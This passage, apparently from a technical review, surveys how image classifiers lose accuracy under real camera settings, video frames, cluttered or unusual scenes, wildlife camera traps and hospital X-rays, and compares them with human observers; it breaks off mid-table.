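Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a studio to test these settings one combination at a time. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in an otherwise completely dark room, and photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and again with the lamps off. In each light, they used 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture for the half of the pictures that form the test set, and 64 combinations for the other half. They also took five auto-exposure photographs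 of every picture in each light. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

The picture on the screen never changes, so two photographs of it differ only in the light and the camera settings. This is a better control than most real photographs allow. The table shows accuracy on the test set for some of the models:

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
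|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, more training data and stronger augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B, a vision transformer | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h, an open version of CLIP | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The 50.2% average over all manual settings is a poor measure of brittleness because it includes photographs that are almost black or almost white. At the worst settings, ResNet-50 recognised only about 5% of the pictures, and people would also fail to recognise many of them.

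The auto exposure results are more troubling, because auto exposure is meant to produce photographs that suit human viewers. ResNet-50 loses 54 points on these photographs and DINOv2-g loses 10. The studio may have made auto exposure look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the dark room around the bright screen can lead the camera to overexpose the screen.

The lamps affected accuracy much less than the camera settings did. With auto exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, although the difference reached 18.2 points at one manual setting.

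The last column shows how much of the loss a better setting can prevent. At its best setting, EfficientNet-B0, with 5 million parameters, scores higher than OpenCLIP-h, with 632 million, does under auto exposure. But the researchers found the best setting by trying all 27 on the labelled test photographs, and someone installing a camera in a new place has no such labels. Even at its best setting, ResNet-50 scores 6 points lower than on the originals, and some of that loss may come simply from photographing a screen.

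Photographs taken at the best settings for a model can also look wrong to people. In examples from Baek and colleagues, some photographs from the best settings are so light that the object is hard to make out, while some from the worst settings look clearer. Auto exposure is designed to suit human taste, whereas a classifier does best on pictures that produce the features it learned in training. A washed-out photograph may still contain small differences in pixel values that a network can use but people cannot see. However, these are only examples, and the study did not measure how often people could name the objects.

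### A gain on simulated damage that did not carry over

If ImageNet-C imitated real cameras well, training that helps on one test should help on the other. Baek and colleagues checked this by training ResNet-50 further on several versions of the same pictures. Mild digital edits changed colours and reduced the number of brightness levels, while two other methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, distorted the pictures more heavily. In some versions, studio photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES replaced half of the training pictures.

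| Added in training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond cropping, resizing and mirroring | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Mild edits | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Mild and strong edits | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Studio photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Studio photographs and mild edits | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Studio photographs, mild and strong edits | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

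The strong edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The drop may be chance, although Baek and colleagues treat it as a real loss. It is very small, the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures, and the results have no margins of error. The mild edits also raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 0.8 points when the training set had no studio photographs and lowered it by 1.3 points when it did. It is safer to conclude only that the strong edits greatly improved accuracy on simulated damage but did not improve it on real photographs.

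Training on studio photographs had roughly the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C. Part of the ImageNet-ES gain may come from learning features of the equipment, because the training and test photographs were taken with the same camera and screen in the same room.

The previous table seems to conflict with this, since the ResNet-50 with stronger augmentation scored 11 points higher over all manual settings than the ordinary one. That network used the same two methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, but it was also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. The extra data could explain the difference.

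### Choosing a photograph by the model's confidence

A camera could avoid bad settings by taking several photographs and keeping the one that suits the model. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a method of this kind called Lens. It photographs a scene $s$ at each setting $p$ from a list $P$, runs the classifier $f$ on every photograph $x_{s,p}$, and keeps the setting

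$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \max_{c}\ \text{softmax}\big(f(x_{s,p})\big)_c$$

Lens keeps the photograph whose top label $c$ has the highest probability and answers with that label. Suppose a classifier labels a dark photograph of a beagle "beagle" with a probability of 55%, a medium one "beagle" with 80%, and a bright one "teddy bear" with 30%. Lens picks the medium photograph and gets the right answer. If the classifier had given "teddy bear" 90% instead of 30%, Lens would have picked the bright photograph and got the wrong answer, even though the classifier labeled the other two photographs correctly.

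The method needs no labels and no change to the network. To test it under more varied lighting, Baek and colleagues made a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and took 192,000 photographs of them under six lighting conditions that differed in brightness and direction. A print only reflects light, so the lamps change its appearance far more than that of a glowing screen.

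| Model | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 62.0% | 83.5% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

Auto exposure did even worse on the prints than on the screen, so a glowing screen in a dark room cannot be the only cause of its failures. Lens gained about 26 points on average in both sets.

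The comparison with auto exposure favours Lens in that Lens had 27 photographs to choose from and auto exposure had one. A fixed setting chosen in advance is a fairer comparison. For each of the eleven models in the 2024 study, the best fixed setting scored slightly higher than Lens on the screen photographs. With ResNet-50, for example, it scored 80.1% against 78.6% for Lens. But each of these settings was specific to one model and one studio, and finding it required labelled photographs. When Baek and colleagues looked for a single setting for all 12 models and both sets, the best one averaged 73.4% on the screen and 58.3% on the prints. Lens clearly outperformed this setting on the screen, but by only 1.5 points on the prints.

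Lens can choose a bad photograph if the classifier gives a wrong label a high probability. To estimate how much this lowers accuracy, Baek and colleagues calculated the accuracy of perfect selection, which always picks a photograph that the classifier labels correctly if there is one. Perfect selection would average 95.4% on the screen and 77.3% on the prints, about 10 and 17 points above Lens. They attribute the difference to overconfidence, but some of it is luck, since a classifier with 27 attempts will sometimes get the label right by accident. With perfect selection, ResNet-50 would score 92.4% on the screen photographs, more than the 86.0% it scores on the originals.

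Lens is also too slow for a moving car, since shooting all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds per scene. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. On the screen, a version of EfficientNet-B0 did as well with these 18 settings (78.6%) as with all 27 (77.8%). On the prints, its accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because short exposures leave a dimly lit print too dark.

### Several photographs and a vote

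CLIP also loses accuracy in the studio. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original pictures to 49.0% on the screen photographs taken with auto exposure. On screen photographs chosen by Lens, its accuracy was 82.5%. On the prints, it was 37.7% with auto exposure and 61.1% with Lens.

For many of the prints that Lens got wrong, the chosen photograph produced values inside the network far from those that ordinary ImageNet pictures produce. A high probability therefore did not guarantee that the network was processing the photograph normally.

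Their own method, MVP, uses this distance to choose among the 27 photographs. It measures the mean and variance of the values each photograph produces in the network's first three layers, and keeps the five photographs whose statistics are closest to those of ImageNet pictures. It then makes 63 randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each, which gives 320 versions including the originals, and keeps the 3% that the network classifies with the most certainty. MVP chooses the label by a vote among the predictions for these nine or so versions.

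MVP scored 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints, using a version of CLIP with some extra training on labelled images. The same version scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, so the new way of choosing and voting added about 3 points. The gain over plain CLIP's 82.5% and 61.1% is larger because it also includes the effect of the extra training. When Im and colleagues used plain CLIP and compared the photographs with web images instead of ImageNet, MVP scored 82.5% on the screen, the same as Lens, and 63.9% on the prints.

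Most of the benefit on the screen seems to come from having several photographs. Voting with five random photographs gave 86.5%, only slightly less than with the five chosen ones. On the prints, random photographs gave 61.9%, about 5 points less than the chosen ones.

Im and colleagues tested seven existing methods that adapt CLIP to a photograph after it has been taken, and none made up for a bad exposure. The best reached only 58.2% accuracy on the auto exposure photographs of the screen, and adding copies of each photograph with altered brightness and colour made all seven worse. These results fit the explanation that a badly exposed photograph lacks information the network needs.

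### Traces of the camera

The studio photographs were visibly different from one another. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied differences that people barely notice, such as a change in camera type or a slight change in compression. They tested 47 visual encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Two images are similar for an encoder if their lists are close together.

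In the most direct test, researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used image encoders to rank photographs by similarity to a starting photograph, looking for the match taken with the other type of camera. Some encoders ranked the match first almost every time when all the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the match. When the other candidates came from the same type as the starting photograph, success could fall below 85%, because a photograph of a different object sometimes ranked above the match due to its similar camera.

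The effect went in the same direction for all 47 encoders and was largest for CLIP and related models. The pairs show the same objects in the same conditions, so the difference must come from the cameras.

Encoders store information about the camera even when almost none of the scene is visible. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph in a set from Flickr, which left too little to recognise the subject. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's maker from the encoder's output. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makers.

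To see whether such traces affect labels, they classified pictures by their nearest neighbours in a labelled collection and varied the compression. Accuracy changed little when compression was unrelated to class. For some encoders, it fell sharply when pictures of the right class were compressed differently from the test picture and all the others were compressed in the same way as the test picture. That arrangement is artificial, but a milder version could arise with a classifier like the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital. If each hospital used its own scanner, the scanner's traces would be a shortcut that nobody could see in the pictures.

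CLIP's sensitivity probably comes from training that rarely alters the colours or sharpness of images. When Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models with such changes, the models retained much weaker traces of compression and other processing, though traces of the camera decreased less consistently. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, stores less information about compression even without this training, so there must be other causes too.

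### Household objects at unusual angles

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019 to test classifiers on real objects that are rotated or in unusual places. Photographing flat pictures in a studio cannot test these changes. Online workers used a phone app to photograph indoor objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. On those 113, the leading networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

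Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argues that part of this drop comes from the number of objects in each picture rather than from the angles. An ImageNet picture usually shows one object close up, whereas an ObjectNet picture often shows several, and a classifier gets no credit for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 images and gave the networks only the contents of each box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results.

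In his own tests, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The two figures differ because his networks did worse on the full pictures than Barbu and colleagues had reported. One possible reason is that he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on the banana class rose more, from 27% to 70%. However, cropping both removes the other objects and makes the labelled object larger in the picture that the network receives, so the gain does not measure how much the clutter itself lowers accuracy.

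A large gap remained after cropping. An earlier version of the analysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), estimated that the gap would be at least 15 points even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores. Some of that gap may not be brittleness either. Borji found that many of the images are hard for people too, for example because the object is in dim light, and that the images that are easy for networks are mostly easy for people.

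The drop of 40 to 45 points applies to networks trained on ImageNet in the 2010s, and later models have done far better. OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP reports 72.3% accuracy on ObjectNet for its best model, compared with 32.6% for a ResNet-101 that is equally accurate on ImageNet.

### From one video frame to the next

Video captures small natural changes without staging. Within a third of a second, a hand-held camera moves slightly, the focus drifts and the subject shifts its weight, but the picture looks almost the same. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and compared it with up to ten frames before and ten after. Four reviewers checked every pair and removed about a fifth, mostly because the object, background or sharpness had visibly changed or the label was wrong.

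They counted a classifier as right on a video only if it was right on every one of the similar frames. This is a worst-case measure, with a search over about 20 frames. The videos came from two collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB:

| Network | Videos | Chosen frame | Worst nearby frame | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 |
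| ResNet-50, also trained on these videos | ImageNet-Vid | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on these videos | YouTube-BB | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |

Shankar and colleagues report median drops of 16 points for ImageNet-Vid and 10 for YouTube-BB. The second figure seems too low, because the drops they list for individual networks on YouTube-BB have a median of about 15.

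An earlier study by Gu and colleagues found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The two results are compatible because Gu and colleagues looked at one frame at a fixed distance, so their figure is close to an average. If each of 20 nearby frames had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, the average loss would be 1%, but 18% of videos would contain at least one error. This is a rough guide, since real errors tend to occur in runs. The worst-case figure suits a system that acts on any single frame, such as an alarm, while the average suits one that combines many frames.

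Several checks suggest that the drop is caused by the networks and not the videos. Removing the dissimilar and mislabelled frames reduced the drop for a ResNet-152 by only 1 to 2 points. Training ResNet-50 on noise, blur or compression did not help, and typical drops were about 16 points on both collections. This is another case in which training on simulated damage did little to prepare a network for real changes. Object detectors had the same problem. Their standard score, which penalises missed objects and false alarms, fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points, and they placed boxes less accurately.

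Video compression could still cause some of the drop in accuracy. When Shankar and colleagues left out the frames that a video file stores as changes from earlier frames, the ResNet-152's drop shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They consider the difference modest. Leaving out frames also gives the search fewer chances to find an error, which would reduce the drop even if compression had no effect.

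## Comparisons with human observers

Some test pictures are hard for people too, so a drop in a network's accuracy does not by itself measure brittleness. Several laboratories have therefore shown the same altered pictures to people and networks.

### Setting up a fair test

A widely used design for comparing people with networks comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet's 1,000 labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, which most people could not tell apart, so the researchers grouped some of the labels into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16 classes. The network classified the same picture using its ordinary labels. The researchers then added up the label probabilities within each class and took the class with the highest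 total as the network's answer.

Adding up the label probabilities within each class favours classes with many labels. If a network gives each of 100 dog breeds a probability of 0.3% and gives 20% to the only label in another class, the dog total is 30% and the answer is "dog", even though every breed scored far below 20%. Later studies avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities within each class.

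These networks pass an image through their layers once, whereas the brain also has feedback connections that can refine a first impression. To limit that feedback, the experiment showed each picture briefly and followed it immediately with a noise pattern. This makes the two kinds of processing more comparable, but it probably understates how well people recognise things when they can keep looking.

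Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say in *When Pigs Fly* that a completely fair comparison between people and models is nearly impossible, because people have decades of visual experience.

### People's early lead

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested twelve kinds of image change and collected 82,880 human answers, with five or six people in most experiments. They compared these answers with those of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The networks did about as well as people on pictures that were greyscale or had altered colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation.

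The networks' errors also differed from people's. As the images became more degraded, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 classes, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle".

Networks trained on one of the distortions outperformed people on that distortion, but the gain did not carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which looks similar to people. The participants had not seen many of these distortions before either, so their advantage was that they handled unfamiliar distortions better.

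### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how far their failures coincide. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of images that two observers, human or network, classify correctly. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on a share

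$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If they actually agree on a share $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Suppose a person and a network classify 100 images:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
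| Person right | 60 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

The person is right on 80 of 100 images and the network on 70, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of images. They agree on 70%, so κ = (0.70 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.21. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if the labels differ, as when the person calls a cat a dog and the network calls it a truck.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average error consistency was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain, it was 0.711. The two networks therefore failed on many of the same images, but these were mostly not the ones people found hard.

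Part of the difference may come from unequal accuracy. In the example above, κ could be at most 0.74. It would reach that value if the network were right only on images that the person also got right, so that they agreed on 90 images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that people's accuracies tend to be closer to each other than to a network's, so we should expect higher values between people.

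They also found the measure noisy. In their simulations, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people and confirmed that people agreed more with each other than with networks. But the intervals for neighbouring networks in the ranking overlapped, so small differences between networks are weak evidence of which is more like a person.

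### Texture or shape

The pictures with mixed shapes and textures come from a test published in 2019 by Geirhos and colleagues, who concluded that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. This could help explain the early results, because noise and blur destroy fine texture before they hide an object's outline.

The test counts how often an observer gives the label that matches the shape ($n_s$) and how often the label that matches the texture ($n_t$). The shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that this ratio does not show how well a network recognises shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

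Networks often recognise neither the shape nor the texture in these pictures. When they could choose from all their labels, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the shape's label for an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture's label for 21%. People also find many of the textures hard to identify. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about what a picture showed was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

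Kim and colleagues made a new test with clearer pictures that show either a shape or a texture. On their scale, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But the new test doesn't put shape and texture in conflict, so it measures which cues a network can use rather than which one it relies on when they conflict. The result also depends on the 20 classes they chose, ten for their distinctive shapes and ten for their textures. It is therefore uncertain how large the texture bias is and how much brittleness it explains.

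### LAION-C and the newer models

Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for these models. A high score on ImageNet-C could mean that a model handles unfamiliar damage well, or only that its training images had similar damage.

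The LAION-C paper reports that searching the LAION collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Models' scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, while their scores on the new test, LAION-C, still varied widely. When image features were compared using a CLIP model, the distance from LAION's images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C.

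The search results are good evidence that the old corruptions are familiar, although they don't show how much this raises scores. The low scores on LAION-C are weaker evidence that its distortions are new, because removing more of the picture can also lower scores.

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. Nineteen students also classified 600 images each in a darkened cabin. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the 2018 study, and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. They earned a small bonus for high accuracy.

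The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | Change to the picture | Best listed model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiles replaced by small pictures of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Picture redrawn in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Blocks shifted sideways and colours misaligned | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
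| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness altered in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes laid on top | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs laid on top | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best model and the best person scored within 5 points of each other on the first three distortions, but the model scored far higher on the last three. On vertical lines, people beat every model at the strongest setting, although the best model had a higher average across all five settings.

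Comparing the best model with the best person favours the models somewhat. Each student seems to have seen only two distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best model is chosen from 18. A more even comparison could easily reverse the models' 3-point lead on vertical lines, but the difference in numbers is unlikely to account for their 35-point lead on the checkerboard.

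The results depend heavily on the model. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. People therefore still outperform older networks of this kind, as they did in 2018. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both date from 2024, so current models may do better.

### What the stickers test

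The stickers are 16-pixel squares cut from other ImageNet photographs, unlike the whole objects that Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted into scenes. They are scattered at random and hide between 66% and 92% of the object. The test therefore both hides most of the object and adds misleading fragments of other things. When GPT-4o made an error, it typically named something in the stickers.

One large model, a version of ViT-Huge trained on LAION, scored 24.6% on stickers. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with LAION-C's distortions. Its score rose to 67.4% on stickers, and from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines at the strongest setting. The distorted pictures evidently still contained enough information to identify many of the objects, including in the condition where people had beaten every model. The higher scores don't show that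 the model had become robust in general, because it had been trained on the same distortions.

Li and colleagues suggest that some models do well on images with stickers by using the background that remains visible. They did not test this, but if it is right, part of the models' lead over people comes from a shortcut. Those models could then do worse than people when stickers cover an object in an unusual setting.

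The error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, though the chart's caption gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45. These values only weakly support the conclusion of Li and colleagues that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, though it may be true. Each image has only one human answer, so the values can't be compared with the agreement between two people. A large gap in accuracy also lowers the highest possible value. On the checkerboard, a model with 98.6% accuracy and a person with 53.1% could not have an error consistency above about 0.03, even if the model failed only on images that the person also got wrong. Klein and colleagues add that the study gives no confidence intervals for these values.

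### How people use context

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten online experiments with 80 people each. A box marked where the object would appear, then a photograph was shown, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments. Participants typed a word for the object. Their answer counted as correct if it matched a word given by other people who had seen the full photograph with no time limit.

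When only the object and the small rectangle around it were visible, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the full photograph made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. The surroundings still helped when moderately blurred, or when cut into four pieces and rearranged, but cutting them into 16 or 64 pieces reduced the benefit. People therefore seem to use the general layout of a scene more than its fine detail.

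People can also learn to infer a hidden object from its surroundings. For *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022), Liu, Sarker and colleagues replaced household items in simulated homes with unfamiliar objects and showed participants short videos of them. They then hid one of the objects behind a black box and asked participants which it was. Participants did better than chance even when the videos had no labels. Three networks trained without labels, including SeCo, which Liu and colleagues designed for the task, scored higher than the participants who saw no labels. People coped better than SeCo with blurred or rearranged surroundings, but did worse when little of the scene was visible.

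### When context misleads people too

Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into other photographs, some from the same class as the object's original photograph, so that the scene was likely to suit the object, and some from a different class. Bomatter and colleagues later compared the human results with those of CRTNet, a network they designed to combine information about an object and its surroundings. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly, with object sizes in degrees of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

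| Object size | Observer | Original photograph | Suitable new scene | Unsuitable new scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1° | People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 to 1° | CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| About 2° | People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| About 2° | CRTNet | 78.4 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| About 4° | People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| About 4° | CRTNet | 91.5 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
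| About 8° | People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| About 8° | CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |

At every size, people did worse in an unsuitable scene than with no scene. People lost 4 to 23 points and CRTNet lost 7 to 26, so in this comparison unsuitable scenes affected both about equally.

Some of that loss comes from the pasting, however. People named the largest objects less often in a suitable new scene than on their own. Comparing suitable scenes with unsuitable ones roughly cancels this effect, as in Xiao's background gap. The difference is 12 to 27 points for people and 21 to 40 for CRTNet, which suggests that the network depends more on the kind of scene than people do. The absolute scores are less comparable, because people could type any word, while the network chose from 55 classes and received an enlarged picture of the object.

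People made these errors after a glance of a fifth of a second. Neither study tested how often they would still be wrong about an object in an unsuitable scene if they could look for as long as they liked. The results therefore show that context can mislead human vision, but not that people would misname the same objects in ordinary viewing.

Bomatter and colleagues also avoided pasting by rendering 36 kinds of household object in simulated apartments. They made objects float 25 centimetres above their usual place, moved them to unlikely places, or enlarged them to between two and four times their normal size. Each change made people less accurate, even enlargement, which normally makes objects easier to recognise. People were much worse at recognising small objects that floated in unlikely places than the same objects on a plain or noisy background.

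Across 12 combinations of object size and context, CRTNet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. A version of CRTNet that based its answer on the object alone had the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't show that the network uses context as people do. Much of the match may reflect that small objects are harder for both people and the network.

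## Failures in systems in use

Researchers chose how to alter each picture in the comparisons with people, but images from cameras in the wild, in hospitals and in cars vary in ways nobody chose, and errors there can cause harm. Field reports seldom include a failure rate, and researchers can seldom isolate the cause of an error from uncontrolled photographs. They have partly addressed both problems for wildlife photographs and chest X-rays by testing research models on images from equipment in everyday use. The evidence on car crashes in fog and false alarms from security cameras is consistent with brittleness but doesn't establish it.

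### Wildlife cameras in new places

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Biologists often use hundreds of them in one study, and experts then sort the pictures by hand. A classifier trained on pictures from a few cameras would save much of this work if it also recognised animals in pictures from the others. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested whether classifiers can do this, using 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest.

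"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to classify animals in pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine new ones. At the familiar locations, the training pictures came from even days and the test pictures from odd days, so both covered the same seasons. The 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and birds, appeared in similar overall proportions in the two test sets. The main difference between the test sets was therefore the location, which includes the background, the light, and the type and position of the camera.

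| What the network received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 |
| Whole pictures, sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 |
| Box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 |
| Boxes around the animal, sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 |

A camera takes up to five pictures each time something triggers it. In the sequence rows, the network's most confident answer counts for the whole group.

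Cropping the images to the animal nearly halves the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points. Beery and colleagues emphasise that the gap remains, since the error rate more than doubles at new locations with or without cropping. The reduction is the study's best evidence that the surroundings cause some of the errors, but it isn't conclusive, because cropping also enlarges the animal, as it did the objects in ObjectNet. The remaining 11 points could come from differences in light, camera and viewing angle, or from background left inside the box.

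The network may also have learned which animals to expect at each camera. The mix of species differed a lot between locations. If raccoons were common at one camera, a network that recognised the spot could label any unclear animal there a raccoon and usually be right. That would raise accuracy at familiar locations but would not help at new ones. Beery and colleagues did not test this explanation.

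Training on more pictures from the same ten locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. Accuracy was 80.6% when the network trained on a quarter of the cropped pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expect that a much larger number would narrow the gap.

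Object detectors coped better than classifiers, so finding an animal in a new place was much easier than naming it. On single pictures, the detectors' standard score fell from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When the most confident box in a sequence counted for the whole sequence, the score fell by less than one point. The camera traps show animals in new but suitable scenes, such as a coyote in another part of the same desert. These results therefore do not conflict with those of Zlotnikov and colleagues, whose detectors missed many objects in unsuitable scenes.

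The study also gives an example of cows in unusual surroundings. ClarifAI, an online image-tagging service, labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for a picture of cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach picture, they included "mammal" but not "cow". A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows would probably make such errors, but three uncontrolled photographs cannot show that the beach caused them.

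*WildIng* (2026) studies recognition across larger distances, using photographs from the African savanna and the American Southwest. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows individual cameras over time, in one case through 25 intervals and 15,134 pictures. Beery and colleagues had already found that recognition was harder when they split the pictures into training and test sets at a single date instead of by alternating days, because the vegetation and the animals present changed even though the cameras stayed in place.

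### Recognising the hospital

The pneumonia classifier from the opening section shows how a network can do better by recognising where an image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

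They trained DenseNet-121 on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
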